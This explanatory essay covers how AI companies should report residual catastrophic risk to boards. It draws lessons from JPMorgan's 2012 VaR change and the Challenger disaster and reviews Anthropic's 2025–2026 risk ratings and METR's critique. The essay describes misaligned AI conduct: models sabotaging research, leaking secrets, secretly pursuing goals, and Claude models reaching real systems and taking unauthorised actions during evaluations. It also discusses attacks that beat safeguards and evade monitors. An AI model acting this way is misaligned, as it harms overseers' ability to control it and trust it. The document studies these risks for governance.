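The other assumptions belong in a log. The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) describes one that records the effect and reliability of each assumption, when and why someone made it, and who signed it off.

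The page then lists what nobody tested, because directors may assume that the tests covered everything the page does not mention. An entry such as "No attempts in languages other than English" is more useful than "Testing was not exhaustive", which is true of every product.

Next, the page states what would change the rating. ODNI asks analysts to name indicators that would alter their judgements. For an AI product, these could be results from further tests, or events such as a successful attack. If the company writes them down before release, it will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome event later. *The AQuA Book* also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis.

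Dissent should have its own line on the page because an average hides it. The UK National Audit Office's *Managing uncertainty* (2023) describes a Home Office programme to recruit police officers. The department had no data to validate its assumptions about how effective the recruits would be. When the auditors surveyed chief constables, 30 of the 40 who responded thought those assumptions too optimistic. The department's own figures did not show this disagreement. The page should give the dissenter's estimate, the main reason for it, and whether using it would change the decision.

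Finally, each claim needs a reference to its evidence, including the page number. Few directors will check the references, but a writer who has to supply them will discover which claims have no evidence.

### The page for the example release, written twice

The poor version is one line:

"Residual risk: low (1.8 out of 5)."

The company could have reached 1.8 by averaging ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 2 for four harms and 4 for break-ins. A director who trusted the word "low" would probably vote for a public release.

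The better version uses the same tests. Its costs, dissenting opinion and document references are as invented as the rest of the example.

| Part | Text of the page | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Limit the first release to business customers whose identity we have checked, once we have estimated the risk of that smaller release. Decide whether to fund tests A and B. | Board minutes, item 4 |
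| Risk | In the first year of a public release, a criminal uses the assistant to break into an organisation and causes a loss of at least $1 million that would not have happened without it. | Scenario model, p. 1 |
| Estimate | Moderate: about 1%, which is above the 0.5% limit for a public release. "Moderate" means 0.5% to 5%. Our scenario model gives a range of 0.01% to 2%, which does not allow for a flaw in the model itself. | Scenario model, p. 6 |
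| Evidence confidence | Low. Nobody knows how many criminals will try, or how many of those who beat the safeguards will also escape the monitor. | Internal review, p. 2 |
| Main assumptions | We saw no successful attempt in 300. The results are compatible with anything from none to about 650 unblocked and unflagged attempts per 10,000, or more if criminals are better than our testers. Most of this spread comes from two untested assumptions: (A) whatever beats the safeguards also beats the monitor; (B) each tester's attempts resemble one another. The figure of 10,000 attempts a year is a planning assumption. | Test record, p. 3; assumptions log |
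| Tests of A and B | A: switch off the filters, collect 100 successful attacks and count how many the monitor flags. Invented cost: $40,000 and two weeks. If it flags 90, the 650 falls to about 110. B: have 30 new testers make 10 attempts each. Invented cost: $120,000 and four weeks. If none succeeds, the 650 falls to about 240. | Test plan, p. 1 |
| Not tested | Attempts in languages other than English; attackers with more time or computing power than our testers. | Test record, p. 5 |
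| What would change the rating | To "low": good results from A and B, and an outside review that makes a flaw in the scenario model much less likely. We will reassess at once if anyone beats the safeguards, or if we change the model, filters or monitor. | Internal review, p. 4 |
| Dissent | One of six assessors puts the chance at about 6%, which would mean a delay. She expects the criminals who can beat our defences to be the ones most able to break into a network. | Internal review, p. 5 |

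Test A would show whether the monitor is a real second barrier. If it flagged 90 of the 100 attacks, the upper end of the 95% interval for its miss rate would be about 17%, which would reduce the 650 to about 110. If it flagged only 10, the 650 would barely change. Test B would triple the number of testers, so the similarity between one tester's attempts would matter less, though the test would not measure that similarity. The 240 includes the first 300 attempts, so it holds only if the product has not changed, and it still assumes a correlation of 0.3. Good results from both tests would lower the top of the range to about 40 attempts per 10,000. The company should run Test A first because it is cheaper and could lower the figure more than Test B.

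Even perfect test results would not be enough to justify a public release, because the allowance for a flaw in the scenario model adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimate, which equals the board's entire limit. A company that left this off the page might spend $160,000 on tests without realizing that it also needed an outside review of the model before a public release.

The dissenter used the same figures as everyone else but thinks the high ends of the experts' two ranges occur together. In that case, 300 attempts would get through, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a costly break-in, which gives 6%. A director can ask the other five why they disagree.

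### Directors who want one word

A chief executive may object that nobody will read a table and that directors want one word. The objection has some merit, because a word is easy to remember and to compare across products, and if the analysts don't supply one, somebody in the meeting will choose one.

The page should keep a headline word, but the company has to define it before the estimate comes in. In the example release, the board's two limits separate "low", "moderate" and "high". A defined word leaves out the least information when the analysts' whole range falls inside one band. Here the range covers both "low" and "moderate", and a director who saw only the word would not know that.

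The company should therefore never print the word without its range and evidence confidence. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit warns that when others pass an analysis upwards, the central numbers may survive while the important caveats drop out. The toolkit recommends that analysts see later documents before anyone sends them, which is sensible but depends on colleagues remembering to ask. A fixed form of words is easier to enforce in slides, minutes and emails:

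"Moderate: about 1%, model range 0.01% to 2%. Evidence confidence: low."

If someone still asks for the best estimate alone, the toolkit recommends finding out how they intend to use it. A finance director who needs one input for a budget can reasonably use the 1%, but a director deciding whether to release the product also needs the range and the limit.

If the analysts cannot defend even a wide range, the headline should be "not estimated". A director might reasonably take "moderate" to mean that someone had ruled out "high".

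### Checking that the reader has understood

A clear page does not guarantee that its readers understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI can now write coherent-looking documents that no person has thought through.

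They propose that the decision-maker write a personal understanding statement. Its main claim is that "my understanding is sufficient to make" the decision on the basis of the material provided. The decision-maker has to support this claim for the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice to frame the decision that way. Framing is included because someone can understand a proposal perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

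For each of the four, the decision-maker demonstrates five capabilities:

- reason, by tracing how the main claims follow from the evidence;
- explain, by retelling the argument in their own words;
- predict, by saying what would happen to the argument if some fact changed;
- challenge, by finding weaknesses in it;
- revise, by saying how the argument would have to change to support the decision.

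Barrett and colleagues devised tests for these capabilities around an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. In one test, the decision-maker explains the system to a colleague without notes, and passes if the colleague can then restate the hazards and controls correctly. In another, an expert plants two or three errors in a plausible analysis, without saying how many, and the decision-maker has to find them all. To test prediction, the expert secretly prepares changes, such as halving the number of people who oversee the agent, and the decision-maker writes down the consequences they expect before hearing the answer.

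Nobody can master every part of a complex system, so the statement separates direct understanding from "warranted deference". A director may rely on an engineer for part of the argument if she knows what that part contributes and can say why the engineer deserves her trust.

The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not fully understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on it. For RobotCorp, one role-player understood only the function of the AI model's internal architecture, but this gap was harmless because the decision depended on the model's results. If the decision depends on something the decision-maker does not understand, they must learn it, find good grounds for deferring to someone else, or decline to decide.

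RobotCorp's main safety claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The claim is carefully worded. It covers updates to the agent and defines unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products. The decision depended on this number, but the decision-maker's entry for how anyone had derived it was "not at all".

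Deferring to experts cannot fill this gap, because the unfinished safety case contains no derivation of its 1 in 10,000 figure. Barrett and colleagues list this as an open objection to the case. The case still halves the figure to 1 in 20,000 for harm without human malice, and again to 1 in 40,000 for harm from an agent that secretly pursues its own goals. Each new figure looks more exact than the last, but both depend on the unexplained 1 in 10,000.

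The example release has a similar gap. The analysts said that without their scenario model they would have put the chance of a costly break-in at 5%, but they didn't say why. That 5% accounts for about half of the 1% on the page. A director who kept a register would have to write "not at all" beside it and ask for an explanation before voting.

It is unknown whether the method works. Barrett and colleagues devised the tests but have not yet taken them. In the trial, a 12-week exercise, four team members played the roles, each working on one of the four things to be understood. Barrett and colleagues report tests for all five capabilities in each area, but the one for revising the safety argument is still labelled undeveloped. Decision-makers would grade some of the other tests themselves, which is a weak check on overconfidence. It is also unclear how much a chief executive should have to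 understand if she defers to a technology chief who defers to someone else.

Even so, writing the statements made team members admit that they did not fully understand a case they had helped to build. One wrote that a good argument can produce "the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives".

In a ten-minute version for a board, the analysts could ask each director separately, before the meeting, what would happen if criminals made 100,000 serious attempts a year instead of 10,000. The top of the model's range would rise from 2% to about 18%, so the board's own rule would require the release to wait. They could also ask what would happen to the 650 if the monitor missed every attack that beat the safeguards. It would stay the same, because it is already based on that assumption. If several directors get these questions wrong, the analysts should first check whether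 the page is at fault.

### Questions for a director who receives such a page

Under *The AQuA Book*, the person who approves an analysis must review the evidence that others have checked it, and should challenge the analysts. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit asks decision-makers to consider the full range of outcomes and to object when information about uncertainty is missing. A director could use the following questions, several of which adapt ones from the National Audit Office:

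- Would I vote the same way at both ends of the range?
- What does the headline word mean in numbers, and did we define it before the results came in?
- Which assumption would change the decision if it were wrong, and what is the basis for it?
- What did nobody test, and could the worst outcome come from there?
- Who outside the product team tried to find fault with the analysis, and what did they find?
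- Who disagreed, and can I hear the reasons from them directly?
- Can someone show me now the evidence for one claim that I pick?
- Would a delay, a pilot or a smaller release hold up better if the estimate is wrong?
- What on this page do I not understand, and does my vote depend on it?

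## Keeping the indicator honest from one report to the next

In six months the board in the example release will get another page and compare its headline with "Moderate: about 1%". The comparison is fair only if both figures mean the same thing. That meaning can change over several reports, even if nobody intends to mislead the board.

### How an indicator drifts

A change of method can look like a change in risk. The scenario model for the example release had an average of about 0.55% and a median of 0.15%. An analyst who switched from the average to the median in the next report would cut the model's figure by almost three quarters, even though the product had not changed.

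Staff may also start working towards the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood gave an example in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). English ambulance services had a target of reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and at some of them a suspicious number of recorded times fell just under eight minutes. If an AI company's launch date depended on the attack success rate, engineers would have good reason to train the model against the attacks that worked in the last round. The rate would fall without anyone cheating, but the product might be no safer against a new attack. The company can partly prevent this by keeping some attacks secret from the engineers and replacing them regularly.

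Caveats tend to drop out of a report as it moves up to the board. Suppose four managers in turn shorten a report, and each has a 70% chance of keeping a particular caveat. That caveat will reach the board only 24% of the time. Each manager may have made a sensible cut, since none knew which caveat the directors would need.

Finally, a quiet period is weak evidence of safety, though people take it as proof. The analysts already expected a year of public release to pass without a costly break-in, with a probability of about 99%. One such year should lower the estimated chance of a costly break-in from about 1% to a little over 0.9%, and only if the company is sure that it would have heard of one. If the assistant went only to checked customers that year, the lack of a break-in is even weaker evidence about the risk of a public release.

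### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed. JPMorgan Chase published its VaR as the daily loss it expected to exceed on about one trading day in 20.

In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, held a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The office's VaR rose above its $95 million limit and helped push the bank's total VaR above its $125 million limit. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, describes how staff asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, to raise the bank's limit temporarily. They told him that a better model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. He approved the increase.

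The bank adopted the new model at the end of January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not reduced their position, and they increased its face value from about $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

Part of the fall in VaR came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's own management task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the relative change is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The task force thought the error probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered the VaR.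 Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) calls spreadsheet errors very common and notes that other users can add more as a file circulates.

The task force also found that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The office was over its limit and needed a lower number, so it put some pressure on the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly. They approved the model despite problems in how it operated.

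Senior managers knew that the model was changing, though they had heard about it as good news, but investors did not know. In April the bank reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office. In May it went back to the older model and restated the figure as $129 million, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012). The bank later told US regulators that it had not been obliged to disclose the change earlier because it had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report, according to a news report reprinted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*. Whether or not the bank was right about the law, readers of the April figure could not tell that a new model had produced it.

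Other measures had signalled the danger. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. In February, a measure of extreme losses over a year, which the bank calculated for its regulators, projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The projection came close to the final loss partly by luck, because the measure describes a very bad year, not a typical one. But having several indicators does little for a company if staff accept the one that falls and explain away those that rise.

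JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter of 2012 as poor. The bank's published losses were also unreliable. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the full losses went undetected partly because an internal control function was ineffective, although the bank's May quarterly report had said its disclosure controls were effective.

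Traders built the position and managers let it grow, so the spreadsheet did not cause the loss alone. But the lower VaR removed a limit that might have forced someone to stop them.

### The space shuttle

JPMorgan's measure changed within days, whereas NASA managers kept the same very low estimate of risk for years as evidence against it built up.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in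 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The same split appeared over the main engines alone.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of an engine failure that destroys the shuttle |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

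For comparison, a range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public from failed launches, had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought special care might bring the rate down to 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

NASA had also flown the shuttle 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a record was 79% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the record was only 1.3 times as probable under the managers' figure. It was also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 1 in 9. The loss on the 25th flight was far more informative, because 24 successes followed by a loss are nearly 800 times as probable at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

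Feynman's description of NASA's reasoning is more useful to a board than the numbers. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on several earlier flights hot gas had eroded them, which the designers had never intended. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load has no safety factor, because it was not supposed to crack at all. At each review, officials accepted the earlier flights' survival as a reason to fly again, and their standards slowly slipped.

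He offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the shuttle, or they may have sincerely believed it, in which case they were barely communicating with their own engineers. He did not decide between the two in the appendix. In either case, a board page that showed both estimates and named the group behind each would have helped.

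### Procedures for the next report

When analysts want to change a method, even to a better one, they should run the old and new methods on the same data and show both results in at least the next two reports. If the new method halves the estimate, someone outside the team that benefits should explain the difference before the company relies on the new estimate. A JPMorgan report that did this in January 2012 would have shown $132 million under the old method and $66 million under the new one.

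Each change in the estimate also needs a label: new evidence, new method or new exposure. Evidence is what the company has learned about the product or its attackers. Exposure is how much the product is used and attacked. Suppose three things happen before the next report on a public release of the example product. Test A shows that the monitor catches most attacks that beat the safeguards, and the scenario model's average falls from 0.55% to 0.2%. The company plans to sell in more countries and now expects 20,000 serious attempts a year instead of 10,000. The analysts also drop the allowance for a flaw in the scenario model because a colleague finds it too speculative.

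| Change | Kind | Estimate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| First report | | 1.0% |
| Good result from test A | New evidence | 0.7% |
| Twice as many attempts | New exposure | 1.3% |
| No allowance for a flaw in the model | New method | 0.4% |

A slide with only the two headline figures would show the risk falling from 1.0% to 0.4%, below the board's limit of 0.5%, but under the old method the estimate would have risen. If the analysts had dropped the allowance because an outside review found the model sound, the last row would count as new evidence, and they could cite the review. The size of each step depends on the order of the rows, so the company should use the same order in every report and put changes of method last.

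The company should also state in advance what would raise the rating, and by how much. Vague triggers such as "a significant decline in monitoring" leave room for argument over whether they have been met. A better trigger would be: "If the monitor misses more than 20 of the 200 harmful transcripts we plant each quarter, the rating goes up one level until we know why." If the monitor still catches 94% of harmful transcripts, this trigger will go off by chance in only about one test in 100. If detection has dropped to 85%, it will go off about 97% of the time. The trigger should raise the rating automatically, and management should have to justify lowering it again, because Feynman found NASA officials doing the opposite.

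When a past rating turns out to be wrong, the company should correct it where readers will see it, as Anthropic has done with one of its own. The company should give the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change, and say whether the board would have decided differently. Quietly replacing the old figure in a chart makes the trend look smooth and hides how often the analysts are wrong, which is one of the best clues to how much to trust the current estimate.

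Reports should also record dissent, for the same reason. One assessor of the example release put the chance of a costly break-in at about 6%. The next report should repeat her estimate, or say that she has changed her mind and why. If she has left the company, the report should still respond to her reasons. Over several years, the board can see whether the dissenters or the majority were right more often.

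### What banks were told to do, and how far they got

During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many banks could not add up their exposures quickly or accurately. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, published *Principles for Effective Risk Data Aggregation and Risk Reporting*, known as BCBS 239. Eleven of its fourteen principles apply to banks, and the other three apply to their supervisors.

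Under the principles, a bank's board and senior managers are responsible for knowing the limits of the data in their reports, including which risks the reports leave out. Staff should collect data largely automatically, and where they still rely on spreadsheets, the bank needs controls over who can change them and how. Reports should be accurate, and staff should reconcile them with other records so that two departments cannot give the board different totals for the same exposure. Reports should be complete, clear and frequent enough for the decisions they serve, and a bank should be able to produce them quickly in a crisis.

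The reconciliation rule is the easiest for an AI company to borrow. Every figure on the board page should be traceable to one test record for one version of the product, and someone who did not write the page should be able to reproduce it. The 1% for the example release would only partly meet this rule, because it relies on an unexplained 5%.

The Basel Committee expected the world's most systemically important banks to comply with the principles by January 2016. Its November 2023 progress report covered 31 of them, and supervisors judged that only two fully complied with all the principles. No principle had been fully implemented by every bank. Supervisors used their own scale, and a bank that falls short on one principle may still report most risks well. Even so, most of these banks had not finished after ten years, despite legal pressure, big budgets and decades of data. An AI company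 with a few major products has far fewer records to combine, but it should not assume that a new dashboard will be enough.

JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists similar recommendations from the board committee that reviewed the losses. They include clearer presentations on the main risks, and more systematic reports to the directors on model risk, model approval and management's response when someone exceeds a significant limit. Such reports would give directors a much better chance of noticing that a unit had changed its model just after breaching its limit.

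### Scoring forecasts of an event that may never happen

These procedures keep the indicator consistent, but it can still be wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, is the natural check, but it hardly works for an event as rare as a costly break-in. In every year without one, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001, which is worse than the perfect zero of a colleague who said 0%.

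The company can instead score forecasts of precursors, which are observable events that must happen, or become more likely, before the harm occurs. Damage to the booster seals was a precursor at NASA. If engineers and managers had each written down how much erosion they expected on the next flight, NASA would have learned within months who understood the seals better.

For the example release, the analysts might forecast four precursors for the next six months. The outcomes here are invented.

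| Precursor | Forecast | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the company publishes a working bypass of the safeguards | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The monitor misses more than 20 of 200 planted transcripts | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Monitoring stops for more than 24 hours in total | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| A criminal uses a stolen customer account to attempt a break-in | 30% | No | 0.09 |

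The squared differences add up to 0.83, so the Brier score is 0.83 ÷ 4, or about 0.21. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the analysts did only slightly better. Most of their score comes from the gap in monitoring, which they thought unlikely. They should find out why it happened and check whether the scenario model overstates the monitor's reliability.

Four forecasts are too few to show whether the analysts forecast well. Even if all four probabilities had been exactly right, the expected score would have been about 0.17, and luck would often have moved it up or down by 0.1. With ten forecasts a quarter, the company would have 80 after two years, enough to reveal large errors, such as events rated at 10% happening a third of the time. Analysts can also improve their score by adding easy questions, so someone else should choose the events.

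Precursors can become targets too. If managers reward a low number of bypasses, the easiest way to report fewer is to search less thoroughly. The company should reward accurate forecasts instead, and leave the search for bypasses to people whose pay does not depend on the count. It should also track how well its monitoring works, because "no bypasses found" means little in a quarter when monitoring was off for a week.

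A good score supports only part of the estimate, because the analysts may predict bypasses well and still be wrong about how often a bypass leads to a $1 million loss. The scores are most useful for comparing people who disagree. If the assessor who said 6% keeps forecasting precursors better than her colleagues, the board has a reason to give her estimate more weight.

### Outside reviewers and auditors

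Analysts who build a model are poorly placed to find what they left out of it, as the nuclear regulators' review of the Reactor Safety Study showed. Some laws may require an audit, but a company can also hire outsiders to test the indicator itself.

Besides the board page, the reviewers need the raw test records, including rounds with bad results, and earlier drafts of the estimate, so they can see what changed before the board saw it. They need to run their own attacks on the version the company sells, with the filters on and off. They should interview the analysts without managers present, starting with anyone who dissented. A reviewer who sees only the final document can check its arithmetic but would not have noticed an error like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet.

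A reviewer's independence depends largely on who can punish them. A committee of the board should appoint and pay the reviewers, and the managers who want the release should have no power to end the contract or edit the findings. Reviewers should report to the directors in person and be free to publish their main criticisms, apart from details that would help an attacker. After its losses, JPMorgan's board committee applied the same thinking inside the bank. JPMorgan Chase reported that the committee recommended that directors approve any decision to hire or fire the chief risk officer, and that internal auditors examine the risk department more systematically.

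Even powerful outside reviewers can miss a problem or fail to act on it. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed the New York Fed's supervision of JPMorgan. According to beSpacific's summary, the New York Fed had identified risks in the Chief Investment Office's trading and planned examinations of it for 2008 and 2010, and another Federal Reserve team had recommended a full examination in 2009. But the New York Fed did not discuss those risks with the bank's other main regulator, which it should have done under its own guidance. A company with several reviewers should therefore make sure they can talk to each other.

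Even with full access, reviewers have only the evidence that 300 failed attacks can provide, and they know no better than the company how many criminals will try. Their opinion covers one version of the product on one date. If they check only whether the company followed its own method, their review does not show that the method is sound.

The value of a clean review depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a flaw if there was one. In the example release, the analysts put the chance of a serious flaw in their scenario model at 10%. Suppose outside reviewers find such flaws 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 4%, and the estimate of a costly break-in falls from 1% to about 0.7%, still above the board's limit. If the reviewers find such flaws 90% of the time, a clean review lowers the estimate to about 0.6%.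 The directors should ask the reviewers for their detection rate, which the reviewers can test by having the company plant a few errors in a copy of the model before they start.

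## Anthropic's published risk ratings, 2025 to 2026

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published ratings of the catastrophic risk from its own models. These are residual-risk indicators because they take the company's safeguards into account, and they use words rather than numbers. Within a year, Anthropic had raised some ratings, corrected others and let outsiders criticise its reasoning in public.

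### The pilot and the four ratings of February 2026

Anthropic (2025) presented its first report as a pilot. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against its developers' intentions. For example, the model could spoil safety research without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

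The rating depended on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The report then went through nine pathways to harm and explained how much reassurance each kind of evidence provided. It found it hardest to rule out that the model would leak company secrets to damage Anthropic, which was also the pathway furthest from a catastrophe.

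They gave no number because they did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". That is a good reason not to publish a figure such as 0.3%, but they could still have published a range, such as "below 1%" or "below one in a thousand". People who agree that a risk is "very low" must have ruled out some probabilities, and a range would have shown readers which ones.

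Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, extended the ratings to four threats.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or leads to catastrophe | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use a model to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
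| Better-resourced groups use a model to create new types | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Directly below its own version of this table, Anthropic wrote that risks "are low for each of our priority threat models", although it had just rated three of the four "very low". Anthropic apparently used "low" both for one level on the scale and as a loose term for everything at or below that level.

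This has already confused readers. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the rating for automated research "stays at" low in the next report, from August, but the February table has it as "very low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the document a company publishes with a new model) said that the company continues to assess this risk as low. Either the rating had risen since February or Anthropic was again using "low" loosely. The blog post counts two of the four threats as having risen in August, but compared with the February table, automated research would be a third.

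### METR's review of the automated-research rating

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the February rating for automated research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic had not shown that it was.

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not automate research in any field. The model had saturated most of the tests meant to measure this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

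Such answers could not show that a risk is very low, however many there were, because an employee who put the chance at 40% would tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees did not at first choose the most sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

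The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Staff were told in the introduction that the results would help the company rule a higher safety level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, because of its earlier trials with software developers.

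A larger survey would not have fixed most of this. Fifteen employees eventually said the threshold was unlikely to be met. If they had been a random sample, up to about 18% of staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. With 1,500 such answers, that bound would fall to about 0.2%, but the lowest box would still cover 0% to 50%.

METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without explaining why automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

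METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic's rating was probably right but weakly supported, and a reader who saw only "very low" could not have known that the support was weak.

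METR wrote two versions of the review. According to METR's summary, the reviewers also objected in the original that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as answering no, although that employee had never directly answered the question. The updated version omits this objection and a minor one about the missing word "modest", because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. The main objections and the overall verdict stayed the same. METR recommends reading the original because it describes the report as Anthropic first published it. METR (2026) had also written two versions of its March review of a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

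The review was not fully independent. Under the pilot arrangement, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR hopes to limit this power in future to removing sensitive details. The outside reviewers of the October pilot had also accepted many of the company's statements without verifying them, and warned that their methods would not work against a developer who tried to game them. Still, Anthropic let METR publish a critical review without removing anything, and it had given METR the survey questions that made the criticism possible.

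In September, Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The company did not see AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The doubling test improves on Anthropic's earlier reasoning because it deals with METR's objection about partial automation. The test may also matter soon, since Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

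### How the misalignment rating rose

The sabotage rating has changed most often. Anthropic has also called the same basic threat "alignment risk" and "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on one new model, and the June and September ratings come from system cards.

| Date | Models | Misalignment rating |
|---|---|---|
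| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, after a correction |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
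| August 2026 | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

In April the risk rose but was still rated "very low". Because "very low" had no defined boundary, readers could not tell whether the risk had gone from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.1% to 0.9%, just short of the next level. The same is true of Sonnet 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares only with earlier models in the same line.

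The definition of the threat had changed too. In February Anthropic included harm from a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes". It also left out pathways that depend on use outside the company, because only a few customers had access to Mythos Preview. The April rating was higher even though it covered fewer kinds of harm, so the rise might have been larger under the February definition.

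On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section, and recorded the change in a dated list. The error would have been hard to spot from the summary alone, since either rating is plausible for a new model. Without the correction, readers of the summary would have thought in August that the rating had stayed the same, when it had risen from "very low" to "low".

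Anthropic said the August increase from "very low" to "low" reflected "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what are presumably the same incidents. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment run by another company had given them internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test in which the testers had intentionally given it internet access. In all these cases the evaluators had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's test when it published its August report on the 14th.

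It was reasonable to raise the rating before finishing that review, because doubt about a safety argument should raise the risk estimate, as it did for the example release. But "low" now reflects both a level of risk and an amount of doubt, and readers cannot separate the two.

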